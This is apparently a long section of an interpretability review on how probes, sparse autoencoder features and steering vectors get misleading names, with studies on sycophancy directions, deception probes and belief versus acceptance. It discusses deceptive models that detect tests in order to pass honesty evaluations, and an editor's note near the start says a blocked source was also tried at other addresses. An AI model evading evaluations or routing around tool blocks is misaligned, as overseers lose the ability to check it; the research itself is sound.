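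If that interpretation is right, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in these models is connected to how their own efforts are going, and not only to what they know about fictional characters. This is close to what Goldenberg and Gross mean by interpreting a situation in light of one's concerns. It also fits Peiris, since failing at a task is a situation. But the maze results separate only good from bad. They don't support finer labels, such as "desperate" as opposed to "sad" or "afraid", and the claims about blackmail rely on those labels.

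---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I did not use S6, the Sofroniew paper. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked it, including at other addresses. The researcher asked for a confirmation, which I can't see. The 0.71, +212 and −303 figures come from your brief, and the rest comes from the other pages. The steering strengths and reward-hacking rates are therefore missing, but I can add them if you confirm that S6 may be used.

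## Errors in naming probes and features

Whether a vector tracks desperation or a lack of options is partly a question about its name, and AI researchers have warned one another about such names for fifty years. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He argued that programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assume what they need to demonstrate, and may mislead themselves as well as others. He advised them to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage from an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

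McDermott's programmers wrote the loop themselves and could check what each line did. Nobody writes the directions in a language model's activations, so a reader has little besides the name to indicate what a direction represents. A probe takes its name from the researcher's labels, while a sparse autoencoder feature starts with only a number, much like G0034, and gets its name later.

### Black and white, mine and yours

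Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello using only sequences of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that linear probes did poorly at classifying each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which pass the activations through an extra layer before classifying them, did very well.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but labeled tiles as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Accuracy peaked at 99.6 percent. Linear probes for black and white had peaked at 75.0 percent, not far above the 61.8 percent achieved by always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game.

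Some simple algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 for a tile that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A tile is black when m and t have the same sign. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe for "black" can compute any score of the form

s = am + bt + c.

A black tile has either m = t = 1 or m = t = −1, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2c. A white tile has either m = 1 and t = −1 or m = −1 and t = 1, and those scores also add up to 2c. The linear probe therefore can't give black tiles positive scores and white tiles negative ones on both players' turns. A non-linear probe can, because it can multiply m by t. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a complex probe may compute a property from other information instead of finding it already encoded.

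*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural categories for this network because it predicts moves for both sides, and the rules about legal moves depend only on which tiles are the current player's. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these categories. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a tile, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. They also unexpectedly found a direction for tiles that the latest move had flipped. Late in the game, though, the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board, so the board representation does not explain all of its play.

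Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, so "black" is not exactly a false label, but it can mislead a researcher who relies on it in new situations. If a researcher trained and tested a linear probe for black tiles only on Black's turns, it would look nearly perfect, but it would get the colors backwards on White's turns. Truth probes that reversed on negated sentences failed in a similar way. A direction for "what the current speaker would endorse" could pass for a truth direction as long as only an honest assistant was speaking. That may be why the output of Lampinen's truth probe changed with each speaker in a scripted debate, though other explanations are possible.

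### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. A model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

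Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked such labels for Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some labels matched their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

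A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and a feature for exposure to hazards responded to photographic exposure. One feature whose label mentioned climate change was active on more than 96 percent of tokens.

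If the researchers had tried steering only on text about drinks, they would not have found the mistake about coffee, because suppressing "coff" also suppresses "coffee". They needed a case like the funeral, where the two possible labels lead to different predictions.

The labels also described the differences between similar features poorly. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response to only two of the five lists. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to whatever came after "cup of" or "drank", including poison, but not to "coffee" on its own.

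Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and did not sample features at random, so we can't tell how often labels are wrong. They also studied only one small model. But coffee should be an easy case, because anyone who suspects that a feature responds to letters can quickly think of testing "coffin". A feature labelled "deception" might respond to accusations, detective stories, the word "secretly" or instructions to play a villain, and someone has to think of each of these before testing it.

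### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 will look significant even if there is no real effect.

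*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some components of its activations still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it helps less with probes in general, because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful". The probe's success then comes almost entirely from its own training and the words in the text, not from the network. Other researchers have found seemingly interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random networks too.

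It is often better to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a random network of the same design than with chance. The Othello result easily passes this test, since linear probes on a random network were right about at most 37 percent of squares. Researchers can also compare a model with partly trained versions of itself, or randomize one block at a time, to see where the information comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A probe that passes has found something that depends on training, but the model may not use it, and the probe's name may still be wrong.

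### A capitulation direction

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind one kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to the answers in 20 different wordings. For each question on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing activations within each question keeps the direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones.

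Before collecting any data, they required the direction's AUC to be at least 0.70 on questions not used to calculate the direction, and to exceed a threshold based on the same procedure's results with shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in switches after removal (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
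|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The direction in the smaller Qwen model was statistically significant, but removing it had no detectable effect. A study that required only significance would have reported it as a discovery. In the larger Qwen model, removing the direction lowered the rate of switching from 17.8 to 13.0 percent.

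Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's AUC predicts whether it matters to the model, while significance does not. The smaller Qwen model supports this only weakly, because its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen 7B. The Llama result is more informative, because the direction met both requirements, yet the interval rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. However, three models that differ in many other ways can't establish a general rule. Even when removing a direction has no effect, the model may still use the information, because other pathways may also carry it, as Barez and colleagues point out.

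The name "capitulation" is also somewhat uncertain. Whenever a model gave in to one objection on a question and resisted another, the two objections were of different types, such as an appeal to an expert and an expression of distress. The direction could therefore partly encode the type of objection. In a later check, directions computed separately for each type all pointed at least roughly the same way, though one pair in Qwen 7B had a cosine of only 0.10.

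### What drives a probe's score

A model may need to recognize something it never says. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then describes what the platform did about it. The model may recognize the abuse and still predict the harmless word "removed". In Gemma 2 2B, they traced which sparse features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token.

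Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's toxicity score lowered that score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but changed the score by less than 1. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers picked each group of features for affecting one and not the other. That selection does not explain why features with no influence on the next token accounted for so much of the score. These features could still affect later words, which this test did not measure.

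The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe. Removing the features specific to the probe lowered its score from 42 to 30 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Removing the features that contributed to both the probe's score and the next-token prediction lowered the score to 3 and changed 67 percent of the next tokens. In Gemma, at least, much of what this probe reads also seems to be involved in choosing words. That is better evidence that the model uses this information than a high AUC would be, though it falls far short of showing that the information affects the next word as a belief should.

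### Why good probes can be poor steering vectors

Even when a model uses a property, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is (1, 0), and a probe that uses it has an AUC of about 0.76. The best linear probe is (1, −0.9), which has an AUC of about 0.95 because subtracting most of the second number cancels much of the unrelated variation in the first. But steering along (1, −0.9) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

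Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in real models. They computed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels unrelated variation, as (1, −0.9) does. As λ grows, w approaches the plain difference in means. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths, which gives 60 combinations. In 59 of them, steering worked best closer to the difference in means than probing did.

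When a probe direction fails to steer a model, the researcher may have used the wrong direction for steering. A better test of whether the model uses the property would be to steer with the difference between the mean activations of examples with and without it, using the same examples the probe was trained on, although this direction also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups.

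Sadeghi and Becker also steered models toward "unknown", using a vector built from examples of questions the models could and could not answer. Where the models' earlier wrong answers had varied between attempts, steering made them say "I don't know" 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Where they had consistently repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. The models lacked the right answer in both cases, so "unsure" seems a better name than "unknown" for what the vector controls. But the consistent answers may simply need stronger steering.

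### Vectors for rival ethical theories

A vector that changes a model's behavior in the expected way may still have the wrong name, because it may act through something it shares with vectors for related concepts. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian might both refuse to deceive a friend, but they often disagree, for example about a lie that would save a life.

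The researchers built a vector for each theory in three models by contrasting an instruction to apply the theory with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They steered the models on moral dilemmas that they had not used to build the vectors, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Their main measure was

selectivity = change in the target theory's score − change in the rival's score.

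Telling a model to apply one of the theories raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, giving a selectivity between about 0.75 and 1. The vectors moved both scores together, and on each score the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. In some cases the two vectors produced the same answer word for word, so the result does not depend entirely on the model that did the scoring.

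To see why, write the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian one as s − d, so that s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, then

|s|² = (1 + c)/2 and |d|² = (1 − c)/2.

In these models, d, the part in which the two vectors differed, made up only 5 to 8 percent of their squared length, so the cosine between them was 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part closely matched the effect of an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework. Both vectors therefore mostly pushed the model to reason like an ethicist.

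The usual control, a random vector, can't reveal that the two theories' names cover mostly one behavior. It has no connection with ethics, so both theories' vectors would look effective beside it. Pooling agreement and praise under "sycophancy" caused a similar problem, though in that case two behaviors shared one name.

The main experiment used fairly weak steering, and none of the vectors raised its own theory's score enough to be useful on the new dilemmas. This could make the two vectors look more alike than they are. But they still moved both scores in the same direction at twice the natural strength (the size of the average difference between the two instructions). The method also worked for tone, since the optimistic and pessimistic vectors each moved the model toward their own tone.

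Xu and Sun conclude that a vector controls whatever differs between the examples used to build it, which may not be what its name suggests. The emotion vectors are less prone to this problem because each emotion was contrasted with the others, although similar emotions may differ too little for the contrast to help.

### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem when brain scanning became common. In a typical experiment, people do a task that should involve some mental process, such as fear, and the scanner shows which regions become more active. In reverse inference, a researcher sees that a region is active and concludes that the person is afraid. Russell Poldrack criticized this reasoning in 2006 because most brain regions take part in many different processes.

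Bayes' theorem gives the size of the problem:

P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / P(active).

Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks involve fear, and a region is active in 80 percent of those tasks and 40 percent of the others. It will be active in 16 tasks with fear and 32 without, so only a third of the tasks in which it is active involve fear, even though the 80 percent figure that linked it to fear is correct.

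A deception probe can have a low false alarm rate and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 73 percent of deceptive answers but also flags 1 percent of honest ones, only about 7 percent of the flagged answers will be deceptive. The label "deception detected" would be wrong for the other 93 percent.

Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can run a model on millions of passages and measure how often a feature is active when the property it is named for is absent. This test can expose errors such as the label "climate change" on a feature that is nearly always active. But it requires reliable labels for which passages have the property, and these are scarce for deception.

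*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws further lessons from neuroscience. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person is looking at, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize it. Interventions can mislead too. Zebra finches stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that receive its signals. In language models, ablation can also understate a component's role, because later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head. The effect of steering or ablation therefore depends on both the part changed and how the rest of the model reacts.

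Hu and colleagues also recall the history of face cells, neurons that respond selectively to faces. Some early researchers used these cells to explain how the brain recognizes objects. Later experiments confirmed that the cells contribute to seeing faces, but by then researchers had turned to how large populations of neurons carry information together. The name "face cell" still usefully describes what makes the cell respond, but it was much less successful as an explanation of recognition. Names such as "deception feature" may turn out the same way.

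### Tests for a name, and what they cost

Control tasks are among the easiest checks to run. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting them as standard. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. If a probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on random ones, the activations probably encode something that matches the labels. If it scores 90 percent on random labels, it is powerful enough to learn almost anything. This check catches probes that are too powerful, but not ones that detect the wrong property. A probe that detects an instruction to lie instead of an intention to deceive would still pass, because it would score poorly on random labels.

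To catch those errors, a researcher has to test the name against alternatives, as was done with the funeral sentence for "coffee" and by Xu and Sun for "Kantian". The main difficulty is the number of alternatives. The 171 emotion words form 14,535 pairs, so a researcher would have to concentrate on the most likely confusions. Researchers also can't test alternatives they haven't thought of.

Testing a probe in a new context can reveal explanations for its accuracy that researchers had not considered. For example, when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same character prompt, two lie detectors that had seemed accurate did worse than chance. But the test also needs reliable labels, and a failure is ambiguous because the probe may have been tracking the wrong thing all along, or the model may represent the property differently in the new context.

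Fixing the tests in advance, as Aamir and Bin Adil did, prevents researchers from adjusting their standards to save a favorite name, but it also commits them to any mistakes in the tests. Some of the objections they put to models claimed that the model's friends disagreed with its answer, and models replied that they had no friends. The researchers kept the wording and graded the affected answers separately. Under another rule set in advance, they rejected the best of 784 attention heads in Qwen 7B, even though that head passed a more suitable test that accounted for the number of heads.

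McDermott's remedy was a neutral name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier to apply by using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state itself, and its content, what the state represents. "Feature" can mean either. A researcher could identify the vehicle by number and treat the content as a hypothesis, as in "feature 9463 in layer 18, probably coffee". Researchers could likewise name a vector after how they made it. "Told-to-lie vector" is a more cautious name than "deception vector" because it leaves open that spontaneous lies may be different.

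Neutral names have drawbacks too. Numbers are hard to remember, and a newly trained autoencoder may not contain the same features. Nobody can use numbers alone to choose which few features to monitor out of millions. Most importantly, a name like "G0034" doesn't help researchers decide which experiment to run.

### Why keep familiar words

Using a familiar word for a feature implies predictions about it. Philosophers had long argued that beliefs guide what people do, so Levinstein and Herrmann could object that a probe had shown only that a model carried information about truth, not that this information guided its behavior. This gap would have been less obvious if everyone had called the first truth direction "direction 12". Williams and colleagues trace how Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism shaped Marks and Tegmark's later experiments.

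Familiar words also help people decide what to do about a finding. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second keeps public figures' home addresses private, and the third sends a user with chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. Calling all three "deception" would be a mistake because it would hide the differences between them, and "suppression feature" would have the same problem. Explaining why a developer should remove only the first requires ordinary moral concepts, such as a person's right to know.

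"Introspection" may be the best example of a familiar word improving with use. Early studies credited models with self-knowledge if their reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model could produce accurate reports by inference, since its training data includes a great deal about similar systems. Researchers then devised a stricter test, in which a model had to predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on its outputs could. Researchers at Anthropic later altered models' internal states to test whether the models would detect the change. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that these results show models detecting that something has changed, but not that they have direct access to what the change was about. Each correction came from someone who took the ordinary meaning of "introspection" seriously, and the word is now used for a narrower claim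 than in the early studies.

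## Which disputes internal evidence can settle

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers writes "The backup is complete" and then deletes the original files. Engineers who argue about whether it believed what it wrote may be disagreeing about any of three things. They may disagree about whether the agent wrote the sentence because it had read the backup log or because the phrase usually appears at this stage of the work. If they agree that it read the log, they may still disagree about whether it believes the backup is complete or is only proceeding as if it were. And if they agree about everything the agent computes and does, they may still disagree about what a system must be like to believe anything.

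Internal evidence is most useful for finding out what caused a model to produce a particular sentence. It can also help distinguish believing a claim from merely acting as if it were true, provided that researchers also vary the model's circumstances. It can't settle what counts as believing.

### Block's stored conversations

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that talks like a person but only looks up its replies. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a remark, A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

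Block's machine could handle any hour-long conversation, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine called psychologism. To show that this doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent", Block describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other. Once we know this, we stop crediting him with the moves.

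Psychologism rules out some kinds of processing as intelligent without requiring any particular kind. Block would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms, and he would consider it chauvinism not to. A researcher could therefore find that a model's answer came from a process that doesn't count as thinking, without a complete account of what does.

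*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that his machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to appeal to its internal processes. For example, a judge might notice that the machine knows nothing about events after the programmers finished. But Block had already answered this objection by pointing out that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years would be equally ignorant and still intelligent.

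Block's machine is possible only in principle. If a judge could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to store 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. We can therefore be sure, without decoding any of its activations, that a model with a trillion parameters is not Block's machine, because it is too small to store all these conversations and yet handles ones nobody could have listed. A model may still have memorized the answers to particular questions, such as a well-known arithmetic puzzle. Researchers can easily test for this by changing the numbers in the puzzle, and they need to look inside the model only if a shortcut might also solve the changed version.

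For language models, imitation is a more realistic alternative to thinking than a stored table. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that when an animal behaves as if in pain, nobody supposes it learned to do so by copying other creatures in pain. Language models did learn from human examples, so imitation is a competing explanation of their behavior. But imitation explains how a model acquired a behavior, not what the behavior depends on now. A child may learn to say "sorry" by copying a parent and later say it out of regret. If the server agent's sentence depends on an internal representation of the log, the agent was not just repeating a stock phrase, even if it learned to write such sentences by imitation.

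### Comparing self-reports with probes

What produced an answer also matters when models describe themselves. Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own feelings and treat the number as a measurement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probe readings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9, and left the question out of the conversation history so that it could not affect later turns. They took one probe reading for the same state over the model's previous response and another just before the model gave its rating.

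Average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose over the ten turns while the earlier probe scores fell. If the ratings measured the model's state before the question, the two should have risen and fallen together. Even where they were positively and significantly associated, the earlier scores explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for the later scores.

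Asking the question changed the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the original conversation, where the user had sent the next message instead. But asking about the length of the model's last response changed the score just as much. Both questions asked for only a number, so part of the change may come from preparing to write a digit.

Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and feeling, which suggests that the models use these directions to produce their ratings. But they don't use them very selectively, since the rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating had a 0.77 association with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for happiness. The models' ratings of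 themselves also tended to rise and fall with their ratings of the user.

Nobody could have learned from the transcripts alone that the ratings were mostly related to the model's state after the question. For models of this size, the internal evidence is a good reason not to treat such ratings as measurements of the model's state before the question. But it doesn't establish that the probes measure happiness correctly. To validate the probes, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models in opposite directions and had another model judge which response better expressed the feeling. The judge's accuracy ranged from 63 to 97 percent. This validation depends on how the responses read, and the researchers accept that the probes may be measuring expressed emotion.

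### Belief and acceptance

Even if the server agent did read the log, it may not believe that the backup is complete. It may only accept this, which means treating the claim as true for practical purposes. Similarly, someone planning a dinner may assume that all the guests will come while doubting it.

The distinction between belief and acceptance comes from Michael Bratman, and Friedman and Duede use it to argue that current probes are too coarse to identify beliefs. A claim that a model merely accepts can influence its predictions, occur in many subject areas and be fairly consistent with other claims, so it might pass the usual tests for belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

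To apply this to the server agent, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately.

| Change | If the agent believes the backup is complete | If the agent only accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The log breaks off halfway instead of reporting success | The belief should weaken | The acceptance may continue if there is still a practical reason for it |
| The originals are payment records instead of test data | The belief should stay the same | The acceptance may end, because a mistake would cost more |
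| An engineer says to assume it for planning purposes | The belief should hardly change | The acceptance should begin or become firmer |

A probe for belief should therefore respond to the broken log but not to the payment records or the engineer's request. The agent's actions should also depend on the state the probe reads. If researchers pushed that state toward "false", the agent should check the backup before deleting anything and warn another team relying on the backup. An assumption made for one task need not affect what the agent tells the other team.

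Friedman and Duede expect that designing a dataset to train such a probe would be a research project in itself. Researchers may be able to use an existing truth probe instead and measure how its score responds to each change in the table. Truth probes already respond to contexts that should make no difference, so if the score changed with the stakes, researchers would need to check whether the scores of unrelated statements had changed as well. The description of the stakes can also serve as evidence. Companies take more care with payment records than with test data, so a mention of payments may be evidence that the backup is complete.

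Friedman and Duede raise the further difficulty that belief itself may be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different beliefs. Someone may say, when asked, that a shop closes on Mondays and still drive there on a Monday. If the agent's beliefs are like this, its internal state could vary between contexts without being a mere acceptance. Researchers would have to find out whether the state varied with how serious a mistake would be or with whatever happened to remind the agent of the log.

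Behavior can mislead here too, because believers also become more careful when the stakes rise. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the backup's being complete, c the cost of checking, and L the loss if it deletes the originals and the backup turns out to be incomplete. Deleting without checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)L < c.

With p = 0.95 and c = 1, the expected loss from not checking is 0.5 when L = 10 and 50 when L = 1,000. The agent should delete test data without checking but check before deleting payment records, even though its degree of belief is the same in both cases. An observer who saw only these two decisions might wrongly conclude that the agent had accepted the claim in the first case and dropped it in the second.

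Behavior in more varied settings could reveal the difference. An agent with this degree of belief should start checking when L passes c/(1 − p), which is 20, and if the cost of checking doubled, it should start at 40. An agent that treated the claim as certain because an engineer had told it to would keep deleting well past these thresholds, until something made it abandon the assumption. Researchers could therefore often distinguish belief from acceptance without a probe, as long as they knew which costs mattered to the agent and the agent took the stakes to be real. Where they didn't know this, adding a probe to the same experiment would help. A probe would be much less useful without changes in stakes and evidence, so Friedman and Duede are right that behavior in varied settings is essential.

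### The behavior-first program

Friedman and Duede propose starting from behavior in general, an approach they call ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis. They take the idea from Krakauer and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that neuroscientists were studying circuits without enough attention to what animals do. One example is a fish that uses an electric field to find objects in the dark. When two such fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying broad signals to the whole fish. When they observed fish hunting, they realized that broad signals came mainly from communication and narrow ones from prey. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

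Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their answers and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that developers can learn from this that they should watch what builds up in a long conversation, without having to decide whether models have beliefs.

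That is a practical advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models had been persuaded or were going along with the latest text. The difference would matter for predicting decisions that the debate hadn't touched on. The electric fish research also supports combining methods, since researchers learned which signals to use by observing behavior, then found the mechanism by experimenting with those signals. Friedman and Duede think internal methods provide only part of the answer, and probably not the largest part.

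They also want tests to be severe, which means that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Severe tests of honesty are hard to design using behavior alone. Suppose an honest model has a 99 percent chance of passing a set of tests, and a deceptive model that usually detects when it is being tested has a 90 percent chance. Passing then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Adding more tests of the same kind will hardly help if the deceptive model detects those too. Martorell and Bianchi mention other researchers who found internal representations of this awareness that they could probe and steer. A behavioral test could be much more severe if researchers first reduced the model's awareness of being tested.

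### Whether models still show too little behavior

The case for internal evidence rested partly on Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that behavioral evidence is "much more limited for LLMs than it is for humans". That claim was reasonable in 2024, when much of the evidence came from short exchanges and simple games. By late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

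If an agent wrongly takes a file to be empty, its next commands may fail, and how it responds is evidence of what it had taken to be true. Researchers can also copy the agent partway through a task, change one line of the log and run it a thousand times from that point, which nobody can do with a person. The behavioral evidence for beliefs about the task at hand may now be better for models than for people.

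Behavior still provides little evidence about a model's desires. An agent that spends a day fixing a company's code shows that it can pursue its user's goal persistently, but not which goal it would choose if its instructions conflicted or if it thought nobody was watching. A longer record of behavior doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of situations. The best reasons to look inside a model are now that it first learned by imitation, that it can recognize tests, and that its goals are uncertain, rather than a general shortage of behavior to study.

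### Interpretationism

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the internal evidence, because representationalists think belief requires a suitable internal state and interpretationists do not. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider when ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to a system counts as a good explanation of its behavior.

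They judge such explanations by their accuracy, the range of circumstances in which they can make predictions, and how easy those predictions are to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is simple but has no predictive power, because nothing except the fall shows when the apple wants to fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" has much more. For example, it suggests that she will stop wanting coffee after several cups. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when a friend will want a coffee.

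Interpretationists can apply the same reasoning to a language model. If a user tells it that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Explaining this fully through training data and weights would be correct but unmanageable, while ascribing a belief about Lu predicts much of what the model will write. Even a hallucination can fit this pattern, since a model that invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard may go on to put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the belief would no longer explain them. If it were that inconsistent about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

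Lederman and Mahowald do not expect better interpretability to undermine this case, just as neuroscience does not show that people lack beliefs. This seems right for very detailed explanations of a model's processing, but a simple shortcut would be different. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, had beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. If researchers found an equally simple shortcut behind a model's answers, interpretationists would have the same reason to withdraw the belief they ascribed to it. Interpretationists could therefore use internal evidence to predict behavior better while denying that belief consists in anything internal.

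Block's machine is a harder case for interpretationists because it makes no such mistakes. Predicting its replies from 10⁹⁰ stored conversations would be hopeless, whereas the hypothesis that it believes what Aunt Bertha believes would be accurate, powerful and easy to use. The machine would therefore seem to have beliefs by Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria. An interpretationist could accept this, or could add a requirement about the mechanism and give up the idea that behavior is sufficient. Looking inside the machine wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides already know how it works.

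Interpretationists give the example of aliens who behave like us but have a completely different internal architecture. We would probably ascribe beliefs to them. Representationalists can accept this, since an alien's representations could be made of something other than neurons. They can also accept that people ascribed beliefs correctly before anyone could examine a brain, since those people could have been right about states they knew nothing about. The two views clearly conflict only over a system that behaves as if it has a belief but has no internal state with the right content and role.

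Some philosophers see a belief without a structured internal representation as merely a useful way of talking. In the Substack essay *What does it mean to have a mind?*, pauldfr calls it an "as-if" mental state, as when we say that a car doesn't want to start. In a comment on the essay, Simon Goldstein defends objective interpretationism, a view he shares with Harvey Lederman. On this view, beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behavior, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. Beliefs would then be fully real even without structured internal representations.

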